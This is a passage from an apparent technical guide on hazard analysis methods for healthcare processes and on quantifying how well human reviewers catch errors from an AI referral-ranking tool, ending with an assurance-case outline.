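The project recommended analysing the clinical pathway, from the doctor's order to the monitoring of the patient, instead of the pump alone. A pump can work correctly and still deliver a drug that the doctor meant to stop an hour ago.

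Dominic Furniss, who worked on the project, describes a further difficulty in *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article for the British consultancy Human Reliability. Nurses were giving urgent drugs without a prescription, and the researchers thought of a system in which the nurse would record the drug and the software would immediately alert a doctor to review it. The nurses replied that nobody could build the practice into a system, because managers who learned of it would ban it more firmly. A hazard table that lists "drug given without prescription" as an error could also lead managers to do this, so the analyst needs to agree with staff beforehand on who will see the table and what it may be used for.

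The project could not show which method predicts harm best. It was not yet clear whether or how hospitals would introduce the more automated pumps, so there were no incidents to compare the predictions with.

### SHERPA and FRAM on a surgical unit

Sujan and colleagues later compared SHERPA and FRAM in a 54-bed surgical unit at an English teaching hospital. This time the problem was noticing that a patient is getting worse after emergency surgery and calling for senior help in time.

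For SHERPA, an analyst and four clinicians divided the task into eight smaller goals and identified possible failures throughout. For example, a nurse might measure vital signs late, or a junior doctor might overlook internal bleeding in a patient who looks young and healthy. The same conditions came up repeatedly, especially workload, staffing and inexperience. The clinicians recommended adequate staffing, less reliance on agency nurses, more training, and a way for patients to raise concerns themselves.

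The FRAM analysis, which drew on workshops and 31 interviews, treated late vital signs as a variation to explain. A nurse might take them late to let a patient sleep or to attend to someone who seemed sicker. Doctors uneasy about a patient sometimes asked for more frequent measurements and told the nurse to call them sooner than the official warning score required. SHERPA can't easily represent this adjustment, because the task plan uses the score to decide when a nurse should call. SHERPA also treats each step as either a success or a failure, but a late measurement can be reasonable or dangerous depending on the circumstances.

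SHERPA and FRAM led to different kinds of recommendation. Those from FRAM included shared workspaces and treatment plans that allow for complications from the day of admission. Sujan and colleagues think such proposals could change the system more deeply, but that managers may find them harder to approve because they are less obviously connected to a particular risk. A SHERPA table, by contrast, lists each risk and its remedy on the same row. A project team may also lack the authority to carry out the FRAM recommendations.

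The same researcher carried out both analyses, so this was not an independent test. The FRAM analysis also involved many more people, and some of its additional insights may have come from the extra interviews rather than the method. Sujan and colleagues do not claim that either method is better and give no criteria for choosing between them.

### How much two workshops agree

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran a more controlled comparison. They studied a north London service in which pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of five staff used a health care version of FMEA for six hours. Another five, with similar jobs, spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks "what if?" questions about each step. Both groups had the same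 facilitators and the same task analysis.

The FMEA group found 72 risks and the SWIFT group found 61. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks fully matched an FMEA risk, and another 11 matched in part. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further, and none of those 12 fully matched a SWIFT risk.

Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks from the overlap between the two groups' lists, much as biologists estimate fish populations by capture and recapture. Counting each partial match as half a match, the FMEA group found about 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list. If it also found 37% of all risks, its 72 risks imply a total of about 190. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent, but they shared a task analysis and facilitators. If this led both groups to find and miss the same kinds of risk, the true total is higher.

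Both groups largely missed poor communication between the warfarin service and other services, such as family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as the central problem. The task analysis covered only work that the service controlled, so no step prompted either group to consider this communication. Neither group mentioned needle safety or the possibility that a patient's paper record might differ from the electronic one.

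Potts and colleagues recommend that hospitals use several methods. However, the two workshops also had different participants, and the FMEA group had three times as long. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process, found few risks in common, and rated the severity of the shared ones differently. A second workshop using the same method with new people might therefore add about as much as a second method. Researchers would need several groups for each method to separate the effect of the method from that of the participants.

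FMEA scores deserve particular caution. According to Shebl, Franklin and Barber's *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), the method has been part of health care since the early 1990s, so managers may well have seen its scores before. A common version multiplies severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, each scored up to 10. In Chambers's factory example, a planning fault that leads to slow routes and erratic movements scores 7 × 4 × 6 = 168. An attack on the sensors that could stop the vehicle from detecting a real obstacle scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. A team working from the highest score down would deal with the slow routes first. The hospital should instead look separately at every failure that could kill or permanently injure a patient, whatever its total score.

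### Adapting the methods to AI

Analysts have adapted all of these methods to AI mainly by adding prompts. For SHERPA, Furniss proposes listing the AI's steps and the person's steps in the same task analysis, so that each handover is visible. The error list now also includes information the AI has made up, excessive trust in its advice, and failure to take over when it stops working. The conditions now include whether staff can speak openly about how they work and how often a person has to intervene, because people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens.

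For HAZOP, Chambers adds guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In the referral process, the team could use "overconfidence" to ask whether the tool ranks a two-line letter as confidently as a full-page one, and "drift" to ask what happens to the rankings when family doctors begin writing their letters with AI.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI version of FMEA that covers failures in data, models and software tools, as well as organisational failures such as unclear rules about whom to alert. For AI agents, it adds failures of planning and of communication between agents. ML FMEA, which *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) lists among its references, applies the method to model development.

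The added prompts are probably useful for teams with little experience of AI. An experienced team might find many of the same hazards with the plain guideword "incorrect", and neither Furniss nor Chambers tested whether the added prompts help teams find more. Chambers's example is conceptual and does not represent the policy of the Health and Safety Executive, which funded it.

Long lists of AI failures can also draw attention away from the people. Chambers's HAZOP table includes people mostly as safeguards who can override the vehicle or press a stop button, and it gives no reasons why they might fail to do so. For the referral tool, the team should apply at least as many prompts to the clerk's and specialist's steps as to the ranking.

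### Choosing and combining methods

A reasonable rule is to map the work as people do it, then choose each further method to answer what the hospital still needs to know. If managers do not know how the booking office copes with bad letters, they need observation, interviews and perhaps FRAM. If they do not know whether the right person hears about a new blood result, STPA is a better choice. SHERPA suits a step where one person's slip could seriously harm a patient, and SHARD suits a message that passes between people or software. A bow-tie is most useful once the main hazards are known and managers have to decide whether the protection is enough.

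The hospital does not need to apply every method to the whole process. It could map the full route from the family doctor to the appointment, use SHERPA only for the clerk's reading of the letter and the specialist's review, and use SHARD only for the summary and the test results. It could then draw one bow-tie diagram for each hazard.

The evidence supports some parts of this rule better than others. In the warfarin study, two groups using different methods missed the same problem when it lay outside their map, which is good reason to get the map right first. The study also shows that one workshop is not enough. The advice to match methods to questions rests on how the methods work and on users' experience. No experiment has shown that this order finds more hazards than another. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* describes a review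 by Montella and colleagues as a roadmap for selecting and sequencing such tools, but calls it purely theoretical.

If the hospital can run only one more workshop, changing the participants and widening the map would probably help more than changing the method. It could invite a receptionist from a family practice, a patient who has waited for an appointment, and a clerk who was not at the first meeting. If the second group finds few new risks without working from the first group's map, the hospital has some reason to stop searching.

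## How much safety a human check adds

A bow-tie diagram can show the specialist's review as a barrier between a wrong ranking and a patient in the wrong queue, but not how many wrong rankings the review would stop. Many analyses list "a person reviews the output" as the main safeguard but don't state how effective it is. To estimate this, an analyst needs to know how often the tool is wrong, how often the reviewer misses an error, and whether the two tend to fail on the same cases.

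### Why two error rates are not enough

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI system can make work safer even if it performs poorly when tested alone. In Radpour's example, a laboratory researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%. Radpour multiplies the two rates and concludes that only 6% of hazards get past both, so the assistant raises the share caught from 80% to 94%.

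An imperfect second check can help, but multiplying the two miss rates gives the joint miss rate only if the failures are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the researcher missed it. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which the researcher misses 20 and the AI misses 30. If the AI catches all 20 that the researcher missed, every hazard is caught. If the AI's 30 misses include all 20, its check adds nothing. These two miss rates are therefore compatible with any joint miss rate from 0% to 20%.

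Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous case and wants future tests to measure them, but expects an advisory AI to make errors largely unrelated to human lapses. That expectation is plausible when a tired researcher overlooks an obvious hazard, because software does not get tired, but less so when the hazard is hard to recognise.

### A formula for joint failure

In the 1980s, software engineers hoped that two programs written by separate teams would rarely fail together. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, and later Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, showed mathematically that independent teams do not guarantee independent failures, because some inputs are harder for everyone. The same reasoning applies to a tool and its reviewer, since the cases that are hard for one may also be hard for the other.

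For each referral, let A be the probability that the tool ranks it wrongly, and H the probability that the specialist would fail to correct a wrong ranking. Both vary with the difficulty of the referral. Assume for now that the tool's output does not influence the specialist, so that on any one referral the two failures are independent. The chance that both fail on that referral is then A × H, and the rate for the whole process is the average over all referrals:

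P(both fail) = average of (A × H)

The covariance of two quantities, Cov(A, H), is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If p_A and p_H stand for the average values of A and H, it follows that:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_H + Cov(A, H)

The first term is the result if we assume independence, and the covariance corrects it. The covariance is positive if the referrals that are hard for the tool tend to be hard for the specialist, and negative if the referrals that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

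With invented figures for the referral process, the calculation looks like this:

| | Easy referrals (90%) | Hard referrals (10%) | All referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool ranks the referral wrongly | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Specialist misses a wrong ranking | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Both fail | 0.1% | 18% | 1.89% |

If the tool's and the specialist's errors were independent, 4.8% × 10.5%, or 0.50%, of referrals would be ranked wrongly and get past the specialist. The true figure is almost four times as high. In a month with 2,400 referrals, the tool would rank about 115 wrongly, and 45 of those would get past the specialist, compared with the 12 expected from multiplying the averages.

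Nearly all the joint failures are in the hard referrals. Eliminating every tool error on the easy referrals would cut the tool's error rate from 4.8% to 3.0%, but would reduce joint failures only from 1.89% to 1.80%. Halving the specialist's misses on the hard referrals would reduce joint failures to 0.99%. The hospital would therefore gain most by giving the specialist more time for the hard referrals, provided it can tell which ones they are.

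Now suppose the specialist sees the ranking first and tends to believe it. Wrong advice raises the specialist's misses from 5% to 15% on easy referrals and from 60% to 80% on hard ones. The joint failure rate becomes 0.9 × 2% × 15% + 0.1 × 30% × 80%, which is 2.67%, or 64 referrals a month.

Shared difficulty and influence need different remedies. The hospital might reduce the influence by having the specialist read the letter before seeing the ranking. That would not help if the letter omits a crucial fact, because both the tool and the specialist would lack it. Someone would then have to supply new information, as the clerk does by telephoning the practice.

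A reviewer can also make the opposite error and overrule correct advice. If the specialist wrongly changes 1% of correct rankings on easy referrals and 10% on hard ones, this adds 1.58 percentage points of error. The total error is then 4.25%, only slightly better than the 4.8% for the tool without review. If the rate on easy referrals is 2% instead, the total rises to 5.13%, and the review makes the rankings less accurate.

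The review might still be worth having, because some errors do more harm than others. Moving a routine patient into an urgent slot may delay another patient by a few days, but leaving a patient with cancer in the routine queue could be fatal. An analyst should count the two kinds of error separately.

### Dependence levels from the nuclear industry

In nuclear plants, a second operator often checks the first one's work, and human reliability analysts have long had to estimate how much this reduces the chance of error. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a widely used method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst gives each task a base error probability, N, then raises it if an earlier, related task has failed. The size of the increase depends on which of five levels of dependence the analyst chooses.

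| Dependence | Chance that the second task fails if the first has failed | If N is 0.01 | If N is 0.105 (the specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.150 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.233 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.553 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The low-dependence formula is equivalent to assuming that the second person repeats the first one's failure one time in twenty and otherwise works independently. The proportion is one in seven for moderate dependence and one in two for high dependence. Analysts choose a level by considering factors such as whether the same person does both tasks, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether both rely on the same cues.

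When people are reliable, even low dependence between their errors greatly raises the chance that they both fail. If two operators each fail once in 100 times, both will fail together once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent, about once in 1,700 with low dependence, and about once in 200 with high dependence.

In the referral example, the specialist misses 39% of the tool's errors when the only link between their errors is that both find the same cases difficult. This falls between moderate and high dependence. When the tool also influences the specialist, the specialist misses 56%, almost exactly the figure for high dependence. This comparison is possible only because the example supplies the true answer. Without it, an analyst would have to choose a dependence level by judgement, and choosing high instead of low would raise the estimated joint failure rate from 0.7% to 2.7%.

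These levels should be used with caution for AI-assisted work. Swain and Guttmann based the formulas on expert judgement and intended them for people carrying out procedures in control rooms. Closeness in time is meaningful when two colleagues are tired at the end of the same shift, but it is hard to interpret when one of the pair is software. A reviewer's reliance on a tool also changes with experience, so a level that is right in the first week may be wrong after a year of good rankings. Nor do the formulas cover a reviewer who overrides correct advice. The levels are useful for checking whether a safety argument still holds under a more pessimistic assumption, but they are no substitute for measuring the reviewer's performance.

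### Whether people and AI fail on the same cases

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, brought together data from seven studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI tool's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The first diagnoses show how often the clinician and the AI were wrong on the same case before the AI could influence the clinician. The table gives the accuracy of the clinicians and the AI, and compares the share of cases in which both were wrong with the share expected from each study's counts if their errors were independent.

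| Task | Clinician alone | Tool alone | Clinician with tool | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 12.2% | 20.1% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.3% | 10.3% |
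| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 6.3% | 13.0% |

Assuming independence never gave too pessimistic an estimate here. The estimate was nearly right for the spinal X-rays but too low by more than half for two of the endoscopy tasks. Five of the seven tools were simulated, so the researchers chose which cases those tools would get wrong. The two real tools, for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, gave opposite results. However, the X-ray study used only 12 images, compared with 504 video clips in the colorectal study.

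The colorectal study also shows that the tool's wrong answers influenced the endoscopists, in addition to some cases being hard for both. In the cases the tool got wrong, 48% of the endoscopists' first diagnoses were also wrong, and this rose to 58% for their final diagnoses, made after they had seen the tool's answer.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Groups of three workers, voting without AI help, were wrong on 37.5% of the 3,957 items, and the main AI model was wrong on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22% of the items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

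Shi and colleagues also found that the errors of two AI models from different companies were more correlated (0.60) than those of a person and a model (0.41). This is a reason to be wary of replacing the specialist's review with a second AI model, whose errors could overlap with the tool's even more than a person's do.

Tools and people can also fail together because one supplies the other's input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and an AI tool assessed the images. The tool's accuracy varied from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. A poor scan or a badly written referral letter gives both the person and the tool less to work with.

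### What happens when clinicians see wrong advice

Some of the earliest detailed evidence comes from breast screening. In the early 2000s Eugenio Alberdi, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues at City University in London studied software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. For one experiment they chose 60 sets of films that included an unusually high number of cancers the software had failed to mark. Twenty readers saw the films with the software's marks and 19 others saw them without. Readers with the marks recognised 21% of the cancers the software had missed, compared with 46% for readers without the marks. Those who saw the marks may have taken the absence of one as reassurance.

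A later analysis, led by Andrey Povyakalo, showed how an average can hide such an effect. It used data from a larger trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases and the software seemed to make no difference overall. But when they used the software, the 44 less skilled readers found slightly more of the easier cancers (by 1.6 percentage points), while the six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult ones (by 14.5 points). That software was far weaker than today's, but the experiments established that a reviewer's performance on the tool's errors has to be measured separately.

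Recent trials have deliberately put errors in AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

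That difference is across all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors affected scores only in those three, the loss there was about twice as large. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the participating physicians consulted the advice. The trial compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the difference is the loss of a correct answer that would have helped.

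A simulation with 13 Spanish family doctors compared how often they made the same mistakes as an AI assistant when its suggestions were hidden and when they were visible. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. The assistant produced suggestions in all of them but displayed them in only about half, chosen at random. When its leading suggestion was wrong and hidden, the doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). When it was wrong and visible, they did so in 29 of 51 (57%). Many of those 29 mistakes would probably have happened without the assistant, so attributing them all to automation bias would probably overstate its effect.

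The remaining gap of about 17 points is the best estimate of the tool's influence, but chance could explain it. The assistant also helped the doctors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that the correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the company that makes the assistant took part in the study.

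The information a tool displays with its answer can greatly affect how much safety a human check adds. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions, look at an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judge whether the sources supported it, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did.

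The numbers are small, and the supportive sources weren't randomly assigned, so questions with misleading sources may simply have been harder. Still, many designers offer citations so that users can check an AI's answer, and here citations seem to have made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers as well as correct ones. Physicians accepted a correct answer 77% of the time when they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise.

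Most of these experiments include far more tool errors than a good tool would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI system's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, pathologists made the diagnosis worse by adopting the tool's error. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the tool was wrong. The 10% is closer to what an analyst needs to judge the human check, since the 0.2% describes the risk to an average patient.

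Reviewers' own reports of errors are a weaker guide. In a trial of an AI system for complex heart disease, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented information in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists usually identify such errors, and that cardiologists and the AI together made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% figure cannot include errors that none of the cardiologists noticed.

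Warnings can help physicians handle wrong AI advice. In a later trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating the reliability of the advice in each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light averaged ratings by three other language models, so it acted as a second check. It might catch fewer errors that all the models share, and the trial's planted errors may not have included any.

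### When reviewers ignore good advice

A hospital worried about automation bias may urge its staff to be sceptical, which helps only if they defer too much to the tool. In four of the seven tasks that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians using the tool were less accurate than the tool alone. They call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people who rely too heavily on a strong tool stop correcting it.

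The counts from those four tasks suggest instead that most of the loss came from clinicians not following correct advice. They kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice from the tool 1,339 times, and gave up a correct diagnosis for the tool's wrong one 169 times.

Similarly, in a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but giving them its results did not improve their performance on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* attributes this to "automation neglect", in which the radiologists gave the model's output less weight than it deserved. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes letting the AI handle cases in which it is confident and showing its advice to clinicians only when they are unsure. Clinicians would then needlessly overrule the AI much less often, but nobody would catch the errors it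 made with confidence.

Both problems can occur in the same office. A specialist might accept most routine rankings at a glance but stubbornly overrule the tool on one type of referral. The hospital would have to measure both errors before deciding whether to encourage more or less trust in the tool.

### When a team does better than either alone

Campagner and colleagues prove that, when the final decision always follows any judgement the person and the tool share, a team can beat the tool only if the person corrects the tool's wrong answers more often than they overturn its right ones. To beat the person as well, the tool must correct more of the person's errors than it causes. Three of the seven tasks met both conditions. The largest gain was in the X-ray study, where accuracy rose to 88%, from 79% for the orthopaedic surgeons alone and 78% for the tool alone. The surgeons and the tool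 were about equally accurate and made unrelated errors.

Such results are not typical. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized improvement. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the human audits were small, so individual entries may be wrong. The pattern matches the same researchers' conventional review from 2024, which covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies.

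Clinical studies have had similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of different ways for clinicians and AI to work together on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but the teams were not clearly better than the AI alone.

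These averages do not justify removing the specialist. Experimenters usually give the person and the AI the same information, whereas a specialist at work may also know that a scanner has been faulty all week or that a certain practice understates symptoms. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare, serious errors. But the results are evidence against assuming that adding a reviewer to a good tool must improve decisions.

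How the work is organised seems to matter. In an exploratory comparison between studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found better team results where people and AI did different parts of the task. The evidence on timing is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings, with the AI's help either from the start or as a quality check afterwards. The later check gave more accurate counts but took longer, and most participants preferred having help from the start. The study measured accuracy against the same clinical standard used to train the AI, which favours any method that brings people closer to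 the AI's answers.

Designs that sound sensible can also weaken the check. Shi and colleagues showed online workers three candidate answers from the AI in random order, to help them notice when its top answer was wrong. On the items the AI got wrong, the workers' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers also tried 260 combinations of settings for choosing automatically between the human and AI answers. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two. The comparison between workers with and without help was not randomised, and online workers have less at stake than a specialist. A hospital should still test a new screen design on cases the AI gets wrong before assuming that it helps.

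### Conditions for counting a review as a barrier

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. The organisation also has to provide time and make responsibilities clear. A reviewer who is responsible but lacks the means to intervene creates an illusion of control, and may be blamed when something goes wrong. These points and the experiments on wrong advice suggest five conditions for the specialist's review.

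| Condition | In the referral process | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The specialist can read the letter as well as the summary | Compare errors missed in a normal session with those missed when the same specialist has unlimited time |
| Information | The screen shows something that could reveal a wrong ranking | Take past errors and ask whether anyone could have spotted them from that screen |
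| Competence | The specialist can rank letters well without the tool, and keeps that ability | Have the specialist rank a set of old letters unaided and compare the results with a panel's |
| Authority | The specialist can change a ranking without special permission, and the appointment moves | Change some test rankings and follow them through to the booking; ask whether anyone discourages changes |
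| Exposure to real errors | The specialist meets wrong rankings often enough to keep looking for them | Put known errors into the review list and count how many the specialist catches |

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. If the summary leaves out a patient's earlier visits, even a highly competent specialist has no way to notice the omission, however long the review lasts.

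As the tool improves, reviewers see fewer of its errors. Airport screeners rarely see weapons, so some X-ray machines insert images of them into pictures of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they detect. The hospital could test its reviewers in a similar way with old referrals, as long as the booking system keeps these separate from real appointments and staff know that the tests take place. The tests should use errors that the tool has actually made, because obvious invented errors would make the review look more effective than it is.

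The test needs a reasonable number of errors. If the specialist misses 8 out of 20, the estimated miss rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Even if the specialist catches all 20, the true miss rate could still be almost 14%. With about 90 errors, an estimate of 40% would have a margin of error of 10 points either way. A single specialist might take years to see that many, so several hospitals with the same tool could share their test cases.

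Planted errors show how often the specialist accepts wrong advice, but not how often they overrule correct advice. To measure that, the hospital could hide the tool's ranking on a random sample of real referrals until the specialist has recorded a first opinion. It would keep the first opinion, the ranking and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends, and later compare all three with the judgement of a panel that knows what happened to the patient. Recording a first opinion may make the specialist more careful, so the results could be better than in an ordinary session.

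The share of rankings that the specialist changes is easy to measure but almost useless on its own. A rate of 2% might mean that the tool is excellent and the specialist catches its few errors, or that the tool is often wrong and the specialist rarely checks its rankings. If the hospital has only this figure, its analysis should assume that the review catches no errors and assess whether the other barriers would be enough.

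## How an assurance case for a whole decision process is built

An assurance case connects measurements, such as how often a hospital's specialist misses a wrong ranking, to a claim that patients are safe enough. Such a measurement does not establish the claim on its own. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British network of safety engineers, prescribes no particular format. It recommends recording a case's known deficiencies and the limits within which the case is valid, as well as the evidence in its favour.

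### Goals, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) is an alternative with only three main elements. The table shows how the two correspond.

| GSN element | What it contains | Example from the referral process | Place in CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
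| Goal | A statement that is true or false | The hospital controls H-1 | Claim |
| Strategy | The reasoning that divides a goal into smaller ones | Consider each check on the ranking in turn | Argument |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Results of a test with known ranking errors | Evidence |
| Context | Information that fixes what a goal means | The hospital's definition of "urgent" | Wording of the claim, or a note |
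| Assumption | Something the argument relies on without supporting it | Family doctors write letters in their own words | A note or a further claim |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why the hospital accepts a certain rate of long waits | Part of the argument |

In a GSN diagram, solid-headed arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run from the goal to its context, assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported it yet.

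*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument in CAE as a rule that connects a claim to what people already know or assume. Suppose the tool ranked 96% of 5,000 test letters correctly, and the hospital claims that the tool will also rank its own letters well. The claim follows only if the two sets of letters are similar. If the test letters came from a region where family doctors fill in a standard form, the claim could be false even though the evidence is true. GSN lets authors leave out the strategy when a step seems obvious, so a reviewer has to check for missing connections like this one.

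### A case for the referral process

The figures in the case below are invented. Each line supports or qualifies the less indented line above it. G marks a goal, and "Gap" marks evidence that a hospital often lacks.

- **G1:** The referral process at this hospital is acceptably safe. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 referrals involve a patient who needs urgent care but waits more than two weeks, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 end without specialist care to which the patient was entitled.
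  - *Context:* The process runs from the letter's arrival to the first appointment, with the current tool, screens and staffing. About 2,400 referrals arrive each month.
  - *Justification:* Before the tool, 2 in 1,000 referrals involved such a wait. Clinicians and patient representatives agreed the new limits.
  - *Assumption:* Family doctors continue to write letters in their own words.
  - *Strategy:* Argue that the hospital controls each known hazard and has searched widely enough for others.
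    - **G2:** Patients who need urgent care do not stay in the routine queue (H-1). Supported by G7 to G11.
    - **G3:** Somebody is responsible for the next step of every open referral (H-2). Supported by G10 and G11.
    - **G4:** Staff act on correct and current information (H-3). Supported by G7 to G10.
    - **G5:** The hospital notices when a check it relies on weakens (H-4). Supported by G8, G9 and G11.
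    - **G6:** The search for hazards was wide enough.
      - *Evidence:* A map of the work as staff do it; two workshops with different participants.
      - *Gap:* Contributions from patients, family practices and booking clerks.
  - *Strategy for G2 to G5:* Argue over the tool, the human checks, the handovers and the loss of the tool.
    - **G7:** The AI tool ranks and summarises this hospital's letters well enough for later checks to deal with the remaining errors.
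      - *Evidence:* Tests on the hospital's own letters, with separate results for each serious illness.
      - *Gap:* What later happened to patients whom the tool ranked as routine.
    - **G8:** The specialist corrects most wrong rankings and rarely overturns right ones.
      - *Evidence:* A test with known errors; first opinions recorded before the specialist sees the ranking.
      - *Gap:* Often both. The hospital may have only a policy that a specialist reviews every ranking.
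    - **G9:** The booking office discovers most incomplete or contradictory letters before the appointment.
      - *Evidence:* Clerks' results on test letters; original letters on their screens; enough time for calls.
      - *Gap:* How many such letters nobody noticed. If nobody interviewed the clerks, the whole goal is missing.
    - **G10:** Information and responsibility reach the right person at each handover.
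      - *Evidence:* Test referrals followed to the appointment, including some with a late blood result or a changed ranking.
      - *Gap:* Handovers between organisations, such as from the laboratory to the family doctor.
    - **G11:** Staff can run the process safely when the tool is unavailable.
      - *Evidence:* A drill in which staff rank a day's letters unaided, with a record of errors and delays.
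      - *Gap:* A repeat of the drill after staff have used the tool for a year.

The limit in G1 allows two long waits a month. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital would have to follow about 3,000 referrals and find no long waits, or about 4,700 and find only one. It receives 3,000 referrals in five or six weeks, but it may need many more months to learn which patients needed urgent care.

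Numbers also make it easier to see how much the hospital depends on each check. In the calculation of joint failures, the specialist missed 45 wrong rankings a month. If one in ten of these left an urgent patient in the routine queue, the hospital would exceed its limit unless another check caught some of those errors. The clerks' calls led to five more urgent rankings in four weeks, so whether G1 is true could depend on those calls.

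A check as important as the clerks' calls should be a goal rather than an assumption, because analysts do not have to support an assumption with evidence.

Whoever writes the case should note beside the strategy that G7, G8 and G9 can fail together, as the barriers in a bow-tie can, even though they may look like separate layers of protection.

Gaps are normal in an early version of the case. SCSC accepts claims without evidence while a case is developing and calls them aspirational. It insists that these claims be reviewed critically, so that people don't later look only for evidence that confirms them. The hospital should decide before the tool goes live which gaps would stop the launch. It could test G8, G10 and G11 in a few weeks using old letters, so it should have that evidence before launch.

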